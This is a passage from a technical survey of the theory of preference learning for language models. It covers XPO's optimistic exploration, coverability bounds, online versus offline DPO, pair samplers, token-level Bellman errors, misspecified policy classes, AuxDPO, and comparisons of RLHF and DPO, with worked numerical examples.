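XPO, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, starts from π_ref. In round t it draws a prompt x_t, a response a_t from the current policy π_t and a response b_t from π_ref. After the annotator has compared the two, the next policy is the member of Π that minimises

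α · Σ log π(b_i | x_i) + Σ (DPO loss on comparison i),

where both sums run over all rounds so far and α > 0 is a constant that the developer chooses. At the end, the developer keeps whichever of the policies has the highest regularised objective on validation data.

The extra term implements optimism, which means valuing an uncertain response as highly as the data allow. If the high value is right, the policy earns a high reward, and if it is wrong, the policy generates the response and the new labels correct the mistake. The algorithms in the previous section use pessimism because they work with fixed data and cannot collect new labels to correct such mistakes.

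It is not obvious that lowering the probability of π_ref's responses amounts to optimism. Recall that the ideal regularised policy satisfies

β log( π_β(b | x) / π_ref(b | x) ) = r(x, b) − V⋆(x),

where V⋆(x) = β log Z(x) is the highest regularised objective that any policy can reach on prompt x. The reward of b is what it is, so a policy that gives b a lower probability corresponds to a higher value of V⋆(x). It acts as if better responses existed elsewhere.

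### Splitting the shortfall into two parts

For any policy π, let g_π(x, a) be its implicit reward minus the true reward. From the definition of the regularised objective, J_β(π) is minus the average of g_π over the policy's own responses. For the ideal policy, g equals −V⋆(x) for every response to a prompt, so its average is the same whichever policy generates the responses. We can therefore take that average over π_ref. Subtracting, and then adding and subtracting the average of g_π over π_ref, gives

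J_β(π_β) − J_β(π) = E_ref[ β log π(b | x) − β log π_β(b | x) ] + E[ Δ_π(x, a, b) − Δ⋆(x, a, b) ],

where a comes from π and b from π_ref. This is an exact equality.

The first average is the optimism term, which XPO's extra term pushes down. The other is the on-policy error. It measures how far the implicit reward overvalues the policy's own responses relative to those of π_ref. The developer has no labels for the responses of π_t at the time of choosing π_t. What the earlier comparisons control is the past-data error

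q_t = E[ ( Δ_π_t(x, a, b) − Δ⋆(x, a, b) )² ],

where a comes from a randomly chosen earlier policy and b from π_ref.

An example with one prompt, three responses and β = 0.1 shows how the two errors can differ. π_ref gives y₁ and y₂ 1% of the time each and y₃ the other 98%. The true reward is 0 for y₁ and y₂ and 0.5 for y₃. The developer starts with a batch of comparisons from π_ref and adds a batch of the same size each round.

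| Round | Fitted rewards of y₁, y₂, y₃ | Past-data error | Optimism term | On-policy error | Regularised suboptimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.020 | −0.082 | 0.592 | 0.510 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.015 | −0.082 | 0.592 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.00001 |

In round 1, the fitted reward of y₁ is too high by 1 and the policy gives y₁ 60% of the time, but the past-data error is tiny because only about 2% of the earlier comparisons include y₁. If the developer kept the same fitted rewards in round 2, after the round-1 responses were labeled, the past-data error would be 0.31 and the DPO loss would penalize those rewards heavily. A large on-policy error in round 2 therefore has to come from a different response, and after y₂ there are no rare responses left.

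### Why large surprises are limited in number

Call a round a surprise if the on-policy error is large although the past-data error is small. In the example there can be only two, one for each rare response. For a general policy class, Xie and colleagues bound the number with a quantity called coverability:

C_cov is the smallest C for which some distribution μ satisfies π(a | x) ≤ C · μ(a | x) for every policy π in Π, every prompt x and every response a.

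For a single prompt, the best μ gives each response a probability proportional to the highest probability that any policy in the class gives it, and C_cov is the sum of those highest probabilities. If the class contains every possible policy over the three responses above, C_cov is 3, while the all-policy coefficient from the section on fixed data is 100, because its covering distribution is fixed to π_ref. C_cov never exceeds the number of policies or the number of responses. It can also be small when there are many responses. For example, if no policy in the class gives any response more than twice its probability under π_ref, C_cov is at most 2.

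The distribution μ appears only in the proof, so the developer never has to find it or sample from it. A response a counts as familiar once its probabilities under the earlier policies add up to at least C_cov · μ(a | x). Each round adds at most C_cov · μ(a | x) to this sum, so the probabilities of generating a while it is still unfamiliar add up to at most 2 C_cov · μ(a | x). Summing over responses gives a bound of 2 C_cov. With C_cov = 3, the policies generate at most six unfamiliar responses on average over all of training, however many rounds it lasts.

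For familiar responses, the past comparisons contain enough evidence. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the on-policy error by the past-data error times a factor that depends on the ratio of π_t(a | x) to the sum of the earlier probabilities. Every round in which a policy generates the response also increases that sum, so the ratios add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows only as log T. Writing e_t for the on-policy error in round t, the two cases together give

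Σ I_t ≤ c · C_cov · log T, where I_t = e_t² / max( V_max², (t − 1) q_t ).

The quantity (t − 1) q_t is the total squared error over the past comparisons, so I_t is large exactly when the error in round t is large relative to the errors on those comparisons.

This argument relies on b always coming from the same policy, because b's probability then cancels from the ratios. Any other fixed policy could replace π_ref, as could some schemes that draw b from earlier rounds. Xie and colleagues add that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring when β is small, even if π_ref has good coverage.

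### The objective Ψ and the choice of α

The next step turns the bound on surprises into a bound on suboptimality. When the past-data term is the larger one in I_t, the on-policy error is at most √(I_t · T · q_t). A product under a square root is never more than half the sum of its factors, so for any α > 0,

e_t ≤ (αT / 4β) · I_t + (β/α) · q_t.

Adding the optimism term and averaging over rounds gives

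average suboptimality ≤ (α / 4β) · Σ I_t + (1/T) · Σ Ψ_t(π_t),

where

Ψ_t(π) = E_ref[ β log π(b | x) − β log π_β(b | x) ] + (β/α) · E_past[ ( Δ_π(x, a, b) − Δ⋆(x, a, b) )² ].

E_past averages over the same pairs as q_t. Ψ is the idealised objective from the section on statistical error. Its value at the ideal policy is zero, because π equals π_β in the first part and the implicit reward differences are exactly right in the second. Under realizability, the minimum of Ψ over the class is therefore zero or less.

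XPO's loss is an empirical version of Ψ. Multiplying it by β/(αt) gives β times the average of log π(b_i | x_i), plus β/α times the average DPO loss. Subtracting the same expression for π_β does not change which policy is best. The excess DPO loss then controls the squared error, by the likelihood argument given earlier. That argument still works when the responses depend on earlier labels, because each new label is random given everything that came before it. Ignoring factors of R_max and V_max, the result is

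Ψ_t(π_t) ≲ (β/α) · log|Π| / t + √( log|Π| / t ).

The square root comes from estimating the optimism term with t sampled responses. Averaging over rounds and ignoring factors of log T, the bound on suboptimality becomes

(α/β) · C_cov + (β/α) · log|Π| / T + √( log|Π| / T ).

A large α gives the past comparisons too little weight, so surprises add more to the total. A small α magnifies the random error in the DPO loss relative to the optimism term. The two contributions are equal at α = β · √( log|Π| / (C_cov T) ), where the total is of order √( C_cov log|Π| / T ).

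The full theorem states that, for a suitable α and with probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy from the T rounds satisfies

J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂) ≤ c · (V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · log T · √( C_cov log(|Π|T/δ) / T ).

The bound has no factor of e^(1/β), so the developer can make β small and obtain a guarantee for plain reward. But with R_max = 1, V_max = 2, C_cov = 2, a class of 1,000 policies and δ = 0.05, the bound is still 2.1 after a million rounds, even if c is 1. That is more than the largest possible shortfall of π_ref. Reducing the bound to 0.11 takes about a billion rounds, with one comparison each.

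The right value of α depends on C_cov, which nobody knows for a real language model. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, but the term in log π(b | x) makes the loss non-convex even for log-linear policies. Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to become harder as β approaches zero.

### The case for deliberate exploration

Xie and colleagues also prove that online DPO can fail without such a term. Their example has one prompt and two responses, y₁ with reward 1 and y₂ with reward 1/2. π_ref gives y₁ with probability e^(−1/(8β)), and the policy class contains only π_ref and the ideal policy.

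While the policy is π_ref, both sampled responses are almost always y₂. Comparing y₂ with itself gives an implicit reward difference of zero under every policy, so all policies have the same DPO loss on such comparisons, and training may return π_ref again. With probability about one third, this continues for e^(1/(8β))/2 rounds, during which the regularised suboptimality stays at least 1/8.

XPO escapes after one round. Both policies still have the same DPO loss, but the ideal policy gives y₂ less often, so the optimism term leads XPO to choose it.

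The result depends on how online DPO breaks ties. If it chose at random between the two policies, it would soon pick the ideal one. But under gradient training, a network that starts at π_ref stays there, because two identical responses produce a gradient of zero.

The number of rounds in the proposition is also modest at common values of β. It is 6 at β = 0.05 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01, and the proposition does not cover the default of 0.1. These limits are partly due to the constants in the example. If the rewards are 1 and 0, and π_ref gives y₁ with probability e^(−0.875/β), the same argument gives a shortfall of about 1/8 for roughly 3,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 20 million at β = 0.05.

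### The case that on-policy sampling is enough

Even without an exploration term, online DPO often beats DPO on fixed data in experiments. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* offers an explanation. As the policy approaches the ideal one, its responses cover those of the ideal policy better, so each batch of comparisons is more informative than the last.

The analysis uses log-linear policies with d features and assumes that this class contains the ideal policy. R bounds the distance between the parameters of the ideal policy and those of π_ref. The parameters are on the scale of log-probabilities, so R is roughly the reward range divided by β. Each round draws a batch of n comparisons from the current policy and refits the policy with DPO on that batch alone, keeping π_ref as the reference.

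Coverage here compares how much the features vary under two policies. Let C(r) be the largest coverage coefficient of the ideal policy when the data come from a policy whose parameters are within distance r of the ideal ones. C(r) equals 1 at r = 0 and is at most e^(2r). If the current policy's parameters are at distance r from the ideal ones, their squared distance after the next round is at most C(r)/m, where m is the batch size divided by a factor that depends on d, β, R and the features.

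Suppose that C(r) = e^(2r), that π_ref is at distance 5, and that m = e^10, or about 22,000. Treating the bound as exact, the distance falls as follows:

- After one round it is 1, because C(5)/m = 1.
- After two rounds it is 0.018, because C(1) is only 7.4.
- After three rounds it is 0.0069, close to the limit of 0.0067 for this batch size.

If the developer had drawn all three batches from π_ref, the distance would be 0.58. Reducing it to 0.0069 by sampling only from π_ref would take about 21,000 batches.

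The paper's lower bound for fixed data shows that this disadvantage is real. The proof uses a problem with one prompt and d responses, in which the ideal policy is nearly uniform but π_ref almost never gives certain responses. The expected parameter error, measured in Euclidean distance, is then at least of order √( d · C(R) / n ). Reducing this error to ε takes at least C(R)/ε² comparisons, up to a factor of d.

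The same arithmetic applies to a case with two responses, where π_ref gives the better one once in 1,000 times and the true reward difference is 1. Measuring this difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 500 direct comparisons, as in the section on statistical error. Only one pair in 500 from π_ref contains both responses, so an offline dataset needs about 250,000 pairs. An on-policy learner can start with 20,000 pairs, of which about 40 contain both responses, enough to show that the rare one is better. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy gives that response 96% of the time, and 8% of the pairs sampled from it contain both responses, so about 6,000 more pairs complete the measurement.

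For on-policy DPO, the paper proves that the total number of comparisons is at most of order

max( R²/ε², C(R) · log(R/ε) ),

if d grows at most polynomially with R and β is about 1/R. The introduction of the paper mentions only the part with log(R/ε) and calls the improvement over C(R)/ε² exponential. The 1/ε² rate does not disappear, however. It no longer multiplies the coverage coefficient, which is where the saving comes from.

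The theorem requires that the features vary in every direction under the ideal policy and that √C(r), or an upper bound on it, be convex. If coverage improves quickly enough as r falls, the developer can also save data by varying the batch size. The first batch must be large because coverage is poor, the middle ones can be smaller, and the last must be large again for precision.

Keeping π_ref as the reference in every round matters too. Some methods instead penalise the policy for moving away from the previous round's policy. After K rounds, the resulting policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(Kr/β), as if the developer had divided β by K, and with enough rounds it gives only the response with the highest reward. In the paper's experiments, the win rate of REBEL, one such method, peaked in the third round and fell slightly by the fifth.

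### Why the two results are compatible

The on-policy theorem applies only when each batch contains at least about C(R) comparisons, which is enough for the rare response to appear. In the worst case C(R) grows exponentially with R, and therefore with 1/β. Xie and colleagues' proposition covers the period before the better response appears in the data, when online DPO has no signal to move the policy towards it. On-policy sampling thus reduces the number of comparisons needed to measure a good response accurately, but not the number needed to find one.

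*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* makes the same point and describes the initial data requirement as inevitable when sampling starts from π_ref. The proposition doesn't support so strong a claim, because it covers DPO and online DPO but not algorithms with an exploration term. XPO, which has such a term, needs one round in the proposition's own example. This advantage depends on a small C_cov, though. If the class contains policies that favour each of a million different rare responses, C_cov is about a million, and XPO's optimistic exploration has to try the responses one at a time.

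A third result, from *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, is that an algorithm can do without deliberate exploration. It can sample from the policy that is optimal for its current reward estimate, with no optimism, and its total regularised suboptimality over T rounds still grows only as log T, a rate that algorithms with optimism had already achieved. This is again because the KL penalty keeps probability ratios below e^(1/β), so the algorithm eventually samples every response that matters. For fixed β, the time this takes is a constant, so it does not appear in the rate in T. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) continues this work and aims to avoid any dependence on the eluder dimension, another measure of how many surprises a class allows.

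### Which responses to compare

Algorithms for online preference learning differ in which policies generate the two responses being compared. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) divides them into symmetric methods, which draw both responses from the same policy, and non-symmetric methods, which typically use one policy to exploit the data and another to explore. Its own algorithm chooses the exploring policy with an optimistic bonus. The optimistic algorithm in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and adds its bonus to the fitted reward.

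A well-designed fixed distribution can remove the dependence on coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proposes drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from an optimal design, a distribution chosen to minimise the largest prediction error over all responses. Two rounds are then enough, with about dR²/ε² comparisons each. The developer can compute the design before training, but this requires solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses to every prompt, which is practical for a short list of candidates but not for free text.

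*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) covers how the choice of pairs affects optimisation. The analysis uses exact gradients, so there is no sampling error, and a policy with a separate parameter for every response. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If pairs are drawn uniformly from all responses, the largest error in an implicit reward difference is at most 0.588^T after T updates. The paper also gives a three-response problem in which uniform sampling cannot converge faster than exponentially in T.

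Their better sampler corrects for the shape of the sigmoid. The gradient from a pair is proportional to the error in the predicted preference, which is roughly σ′(Δ) times the error in the reward difference. Pairs with a large true reward difference Δ therefore contribute too little. Sampling each pair in proportion to 1/σ′(Δ) = 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ) gives the errors equal weight, and a single update of the right size then leaves only an error proportional to the square of the previous one.

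The formula also shows how to draw such pairs. The constant 2 corresponds to drawing pairs uniformly, and the exponentials correspond to drawing one response with probability proportional to exp(r) and the other with probability proportional to exp(−r). Since r is unknown, a practical version uses the implicit reward instead.

| Sampler | Bound on the error after T updates | Value at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
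| Uniform | 0.588^T | 0.07 |
| Mixed, with the true reward | 0.5^(2^T − 1) | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Mixed, with the implicit reward | 0.611^(2^T − 1) | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

These are numbers of updates, not comparisons. When the gradients are noisy, the mixed samplers reduce the typical error only to about 14 times the noise level, and for the implicit-reward version Shi and colleagues have to discard some pairs with very large implicit reward differences. The very fast convergence is therefore weak evidence of how many labels a developer needs, but it does suggest that drawing both responses from the same policy wastes computation, because the most useful pairs combine a response with a high implicit reward and one with a low one.

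### From responses to tokens

Sums of errors also appear within a single response. So far a response has been one choice from a large set, but a language model makes a separate choice for each token. Let s_h be the prompt together with the first h − 1 tokens, a_h the next token, and r_h the reward for adding it. In most applications r_h is zero until the last token. We can write any policy that gives positive probability to the same tokens as π_ref in the form

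π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( (f(s, a) − V_f(s)) / β ).

Here f(s, a) acts as an estimate of the long-run value of adding token a, and V_f(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a | s) exp(f(s, a)/β) makes the probabilities sum to one. If f is correct, the value of a token equals its immediate reward plus the value of the text that results. The Bellman error measures the discrepancy:

B_h = f(s_h, a_h) − r_h − V_f(s_{h+1}).

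The log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens, so its implicit reward is the sum of f(s_h, a_h) − V_f(s_h). Replacing f(s_h, a_h) with r_h + V_f(s_{h+1}) + B_h makes the values V_f cancel between neighbouring tokens. After the last token V_f is zero, and what remains is

implicit reward = r(x, a) − V_f(x) + Σ B_h.

For example, suppose a two-token response has a true reward of 1, β = 1, and π_ref chooses between two tokens with equal probability at each step. Let f be 0.8 for the response's first token, 1.2 for its second, and 0 for the alternatives. Then V_f is 0.478 at the prompt and 0.770 after the first token. The Bellman errors are 0.8 − 0.770 = 0.030 and 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. The implicit reward is the true reward minus V_f at the prompt plus the sum of the Bellman errors, or 1 − 0.478 + 0.230 = 0.752.

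Xie and colleagues prove this identity, which generalises an earlier result about DPO, and use it to extend XPO's guarantee beyond language models. The constant V_f(x) cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so the DPO loss fits the sum of the Bellman errors along one response minus the sum along the other.

The cancellation between tokens requires deterministic transitions, meaning that the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state. Ordinary text generation satisfies this, because the next state is the old text plus one token. Suppose instead that an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, as might happen when a model calls an external tool. The correct value of the action includes the average, 0.5, but the state that follows is worth 0.5 more or less. Even the ideal policy's implicit reward is then wrong by 0.5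 in either direction, and comparing two responses does not remove the error. Xie and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective needs to be modified for such problems.

### Coverage of single steps and of whole responses

DPO fits only sums over tokens, so large errors on individual tokens can cancel. For example, an error of +5 on one token and −5 on a later one leaves the response's implicit reward correct. But if another policy produced a response with the first token and not the second, that response's implicit reward would be off by 5. The usual proofs rule this out by requiring the data to cover whole responses. The probability ratio for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios, so it can be very large even when each token's ratio is close to 1.

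*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that weaker coverage is sometimes enough. Its state-action coverage coefficient, C_sa, is the largest ratio of a policy's probability of reaching a given state and taking a given action there to the data-generating policy's probability of doing so. C_sa never exceeds the coefficient for whole sequences. Suppose an agent makes H decisions between two actions, and the state records only how many decisions it has made. If the data come from random choices and the new policy always takes the first action, the coefficient for whole sequences is 2^H, while C_sa is 2.

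Their central lemma concerns any function f that adds up bounded errors over the steps of a sequence. Up to logarithmic factors,

E_π[ f² ] ≤ c · H³ · C_sa · E_data[ f² ].

In the example with H = 20, H³ · C_sa is 16,000, while the whole-sequence coefficient is about a million. With H = 10, the values are 2,000 and 1,024, so the lemma helps only with longer sequences.

The proof relies on the Markov property, which means that what happens after a state does not depend on how the agent reached it. Among all sequences in the data that pass through a given state, the error accumulated before the state is therefore independent of the error accumulated after it, so the variance of the total error is the sum of the two variances. If the total error is almost always near zero, both variances must be small. The error before the state is then nearly the same for every route to it, and the error afterwards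 nearly cancels that amount for every continuation.

Errors of +5 and −5 can therefore cancel in the data only if they would also cancel under other policies. In the example, if the error is +5 at the first decision, whichever action the agent takes, and −5 at the next, it does no harm because every policy incurs both errors. If the error at the first decision were instead +5 for one action and −5 for the other, later errors could not cancel it, because the state does not record which action the agent took. The total error in the data would then be large.

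Some states may violate this pattern, but they can appear only rarely in the data. Since C_sa bounds how much more often the new policy reaches them, they are also rare under that policy. The proof accounts for the change of distribution one step at a time, which avoids the product of ratios.

For DPO with deterministic transitions, Jia and colleagues obtain the guarantee

J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂) ≤ c · H^(3/2) · V_max · e^(2V_max) · √( C_sa(Π) · log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

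where C_sa(Π) is the largest state-action coefficient of any policy in the class. All-policy coverage is still necessary here, but of single steps instead of whole sequences.

The same lemma lets a developer convert scores for whole sequences into rewards for single steps. The developer fits a step-by-step reward function on half of the data, so that its sums match the total scores, and uses it to label each step in the other half. Any offline reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the labeled half. The conversion adds an error of order H^(3/2) · √( C_sa(Π) · log|𝓡| / n ), where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions. Jia and colleagues conclude that feedback on final outcomes is statistically no harder to learn from than feedback on every step, apart from factors polynomial in H.

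For a language model, however, the improved coverage bound does not help. The state is the full text so far, so the last state and token together are the whole response, and C_sa equals the whole-response coefficient. The independence argument also does not help, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and expect their DPO bound to help in settings such as robotics, where many routes lead to the same state. Xie and colleagues similarly observe that coverability is the same for single tokens and whole responses when the model generates text.

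## When the policy class or the preference model is wrong

Nearly all the guarantees so far assume that some policy in the class has the correct reward differences and that one reward function explains all the labels. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly for real networks and annotators.

The proof for fixed data uses realizability only to show that ε_stat shrinks as data accumulate. The bound C · ε_stat itself holds for any trained policy. Without realizability, let κ be the lowest excess loss that any policy in the class can reach. Unlimited data then bring the excess loss down to κ instead of zero. Since the squared Hellinger distance is at most the excess loss, the bound becomes

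J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π̂) ≤ C · √( M · (κ + e_n) ),

where M is the multiplier for inverting the sigmoid and e_n is an estimation error that vanishes as n grows, though possibly only like 1/√n. For R_max = 1 and V_max = 2, the worst-case M was 27. With C = 4, a κ of only 0.001 per comparison leaves a bound of 0.66 that no amount of data can reduce.

Wills and colleagues separate two sources of κ. If the policy class is too small to express the true reward, a larger network reduces κ. If the preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, part of κ remains however large the network is.

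### DPO as a projection

The expected log loss on a pair is the randomness of the label itself plus the KL divergence between the true and predicted win probabilities. Only the second part depends on the policy. With unlimited data, DPO therefore selects the policy that minimises

Σ n(x, a, b) · KL( σ(Δ⋆(x, a, b)) ‖ σ(Δ_π(x, a, b)) ),

where n(x, a, b) is how often the dataset compares a with b. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as a projection of the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy class can express. If the true reward belongs to that set, DPO finds it whatever the counts are. If it does not, the counts determine which of the available rewards DPO finds.

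Their example has one prompt and three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy is uniform, and the policy class has a single parameter θ:

π_θ(a₁), π_θ(a₂), π_θ(a₃) ∝ e^θ, e^(−θ), 1.

Let α = βθ. Up to an additive constant, the implicit rewards of a₁, a₂ and a₃ are α, −α and 0. The policy class cannot express the true rewards, because raising the reward of a₁ above that of a₃ lowers the reward of a₂ below that of a₃ by the same amount.

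Suppose 98% of the comparisons are between a₁ and a₃, and each of the other two pairs makes up 1%. The true difference between a₁ and a₃ is 1, so fitting this common pair pulls α towards 1. The best fit to all three pairs is α = 0.91, at which DPO ranks a₂, the best response, last. The table shows the result at β = 1, along with other mixtures of comparisons.

| Comparisons | α | P(a₁) | P(a₂) | P(a₃) | Expected reward | Regularised objective |
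|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (π_ref) | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 98% a₁ with a₃ | 0.91 | 64% | 10% | 26% | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Equal thirds | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| 98% a₁ with a₂ | −0.50 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| 98% a₂ with a₃ | −1.90 | 2% | 85% | 13% | 2.73 | 2.10 |
| Two-stage RLHF, any mixture | −1.00 | 9% | 67% | 24% | 2.42 | 2.15 |

The policy in the second row is worse than the one training started from, even though the labels are unlimited and follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A developer watching the loss would probably not notice, because it falls from 0.693 to 0.598, close to the 0.580 that perfect predictions would reach. Gopalan and colleagues state their result for large β, but in this policy class expected reward falls below 2 at every β, because any positive θ lowers it.

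The last row assumes a reward model that can give each response its own reward. Such a model learns the true rewards from any mixture of comparisons, and reinforcement learning then finds the best θ for those rewards.

No policy can be more than three times as likely as the uniform π_ref to give any response, so all-policy coverage holds with C = 3. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that coverage is not sufficient for DPO to find the best policy in the class. The table supports this conclusion, but the reversal also depends on comparison counts that π_ref would not produce. Two independent draws from a uniform policy yield the three pairs equally often. With equal counts, DPO moves in the right direction, and its regularised objective is only 0.04 below that of RLHF.

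### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction based on how RLHF behaves when β is large and the policy stays close to π_ref. In that case, many different rewards lead to the same best policy. In the example, adding any amount u to the rewards of both a₁ and a₂, and any amount v to the reward of a₃, does not change the best small step in θ.

AuxDPO adds adjustments of this kind, δ, to the implicit reward and minimises the DPO loss over the policy and δ together. The true rewards decompose as

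(2, 3, 1) = −0.5 · (1, −1, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1),

so AuxDPO can fit every pair exactly, with α = −0.5 whatever the counts. This agrees with RLHF in the limit of large β. At β = 1 the exact RLHF value is −1.00, so AuxDPO goes in the right direction but only half as far.

The practical version of AuxDPO gives each response in the dataset its own auxiliary variable δ, so each comparison has two. A penalty keeps the sum of δ · ∇log π_ref over these responses close to zero. Without it, the auxiliary variables could fit every label and the policy would not need to change. However, Gopalan and colleagues expect a model to have far more parameters than the dataset has comparisons. The gradients can then be linearly independent. If they are, requiring the sum to be exactly zero would force every δ to be zero, and AuxDPO would reduce to DPO. Any benefit over DPO would then come from the penalty enforcing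 this only approximately, which the theory does not cover.

Gopalan and colleagues report large gains from AuxDPO. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The starting model scored 25.4%, and training raised this to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. On RewardBench 2, where accuracy means giving the preferred response a higher score than the rejected one, the accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell 8% relative to its starting point under DPO and rose 18% under AuxDPO. IPO did better than AuxDPO in one of the twelve comparisons of this kind. These experiments are better evidence that AuxDPO works than that it works for the stated reason, because they do not include two-stage RLHF, the method AuxDPO is meant to imitate, and do not measure how far the true reward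 lies outside the class.

### When a separate reward model helps

A reward class is adequate if it contains the true reward, and a policy class is adequate if it contains the ideal regularised policy. In the example, RLHF had an adequate reward class and DPO had an inadequate policy class. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) analyse the other combinations in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They assume unlimited comparisons from π_ref and exact optimisation, and judge policies by the regularised objective.

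| | Policy class adequate | Policy class inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward class adequate | Both methods find the ideal policy | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO can do worse |
| Reward class inadequate | DPO finds the ideal policy; RLHF can do worse | Either can win |

If the policy and reward classes are both inadequate but can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and DPO perform equally well. RLHF then learns the same reward that DPO learns implicitly, and the best policy for that reward is the one DPO returns. Online DPO can beat both in this case, because sampling from the current policy changes the weights in the projection. But Shi and colleagues give a problem with an adequate reward class and an inadequate policy class in which online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, even with the mixed sampler from the previous section.

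They also argue that an adequate policy class is harder to obtain than an adequate reward class. A reward model only has to score complete responses, whereas a policy has to encode, at every token, the value of all the continuations π_ref might produce. This value depends on both the reward and π_ref and can be much more complicated than the reward alone.

To test the table's predictions, Shi and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using another GPT-2 model as the true reward. With an exact reward and half of the policy's layers frozen, RLHF did better than online DPO. With a fully trainable policy and a reward model in which only the last layers were trainable, online DPO did better. Online DPO also did better when both models were restricted, which they attribute to the weakness of the reward model.

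### A sparse reward

The same difference between rewards and policies can matter when both classes are adequate but data are limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which a response has two tokens and the model describes each choice by d features. The reward for the first token depends on only k of these features, with k much smaller than d. The ideal policy chooses the first token by its reward plus the value of what can follow, and that value can depend on all d features. RLHF therefore estimates a sparse set of weights, while DPO estimates a dense one.

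Ignoring constants, the mean squared error in reward differences is at most k log d / n for RLHF. For DPO it is at least d/n, once n exceeds about d². With d = 1,000 and k = 10, k log d is 69, so RLHF needs about one-fourteenth as many comparisons for the same error.

The RLHF bound requires an estimator that searches every possible set of k features, which is impractical for large d. Shi and colleagues also analyse an efficient estimator, with the weaker bound √(k log d / n). At ten million comparisons this bound is 0.0026, compared with 0.0001 for DPO's upper bound of d/n. DPO's lower bound, wherever it applies, is also smaller than the efficient estimator's upper bound. The theorem therefore proves an advantage for RLHF only with the impractical estimator, although the efficient one may perform better than its bound.

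RLHF's advantage in policy quality is also guaranteed only up to a certain sample size. Its regularised suboptimality is at most √(d k log d / n), and DPO's is at least d²/n. With the same d and k, RLHF's upper bound is below DPO's lower bound only up to about 14 million comparisons. Beyond that, the bounds do not determine which method is better.

How sparse real rewards are is an empirical question. Shi and colleagues cite a fine-tuned reward model in which 4.2% to 7.5% of the weights were enough. With 4,096 features, a typical size for the last layer of a mid-sized model, that level of sparsity would reduce the number of comparisons needed by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.9. In their own experiments, with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separately trained reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, and the gap was larger with less data. These results agree with the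 theory but do not isolate sparsity as the cause.

### An earlier comparison with a different verdict

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, reach conclusions more favourable to DPO. They study rewards that are linear in d_R features and log-linear policies with d_P features. When both classes are adequate, the bounds on plain suboptimality are of order

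- √(d_R/n) for RLHF, and
- d_P/(βn) for DPO,

plus, in each case, a term of at most β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref) for the difference between the plain and regularised objectives. With 100 features of each kind, 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, both expressions are 0.1. For more data at the same β, DPO's is smaller. For fewer comparisons than features, RLHF's is smaller.

The bounds depend differently on n because the 1/(βn) bound uses the curvature of the KL penalty, as the fast rates for fixed data did, and the √(1/n) bound does not. This difference does not show that the methods themselves behave differently. Shi and colleagues point out that RLHF and DPO have the same solution and need the same number of samples if rewards and policies are linear in the same features of the whole response. The remaining difference is that RLHF's bound depends on d_R and DPO's on d_P, which favours RLHF if rewards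 are simpler than policies.

The comparison between RLHF and DPO changes when the true reward is not linear. Let ε_app be the largest gap between the true reward and its best linear approximation. Nika and colleagues show that RLHF's bound gains a constant 2ε_app, which does not shrink with more data. DPO's bound gains the smaller of 2ε_app and a term proportional to β · KL(π_θ⋆ ‖ π_β), where π_θ⋆ is the best log-linear policy. If that KL divergence stays bounded, setting β proportional to 1/√n makes DPO's extra term vanish along with the estimation error as the sample size n grows.

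This result belongs in the lower-left cell of the table above because the reward class is inadequate but the policy class contains the ideal policy. When π_ref is also log-linear, the implicit reward of a log-linear policy is linear in the policy's features, so giving the reward model the same features would remove RLHF's constant error. DPO's advantage comes from comparing it with a reward model that is less expressive than the policy. This mismatch does occur in practice, and Shi and colleagues mention a 2022 system that trained a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

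Tuning β does not make up for an inadequate policy class in DPO. In the example with mostly a₁–a₃ comparisons, expected reward stays below 2 at every β, so it falls short of the best response's reward by more than 1.

### Preferences that no reward function explains

So far the labels have followed the Bradley-Terry model, under which the preference log-odds sum to zero around every triangle of responses. Wills and colleagues call this sum the curl and measure departures from the model by its average square.

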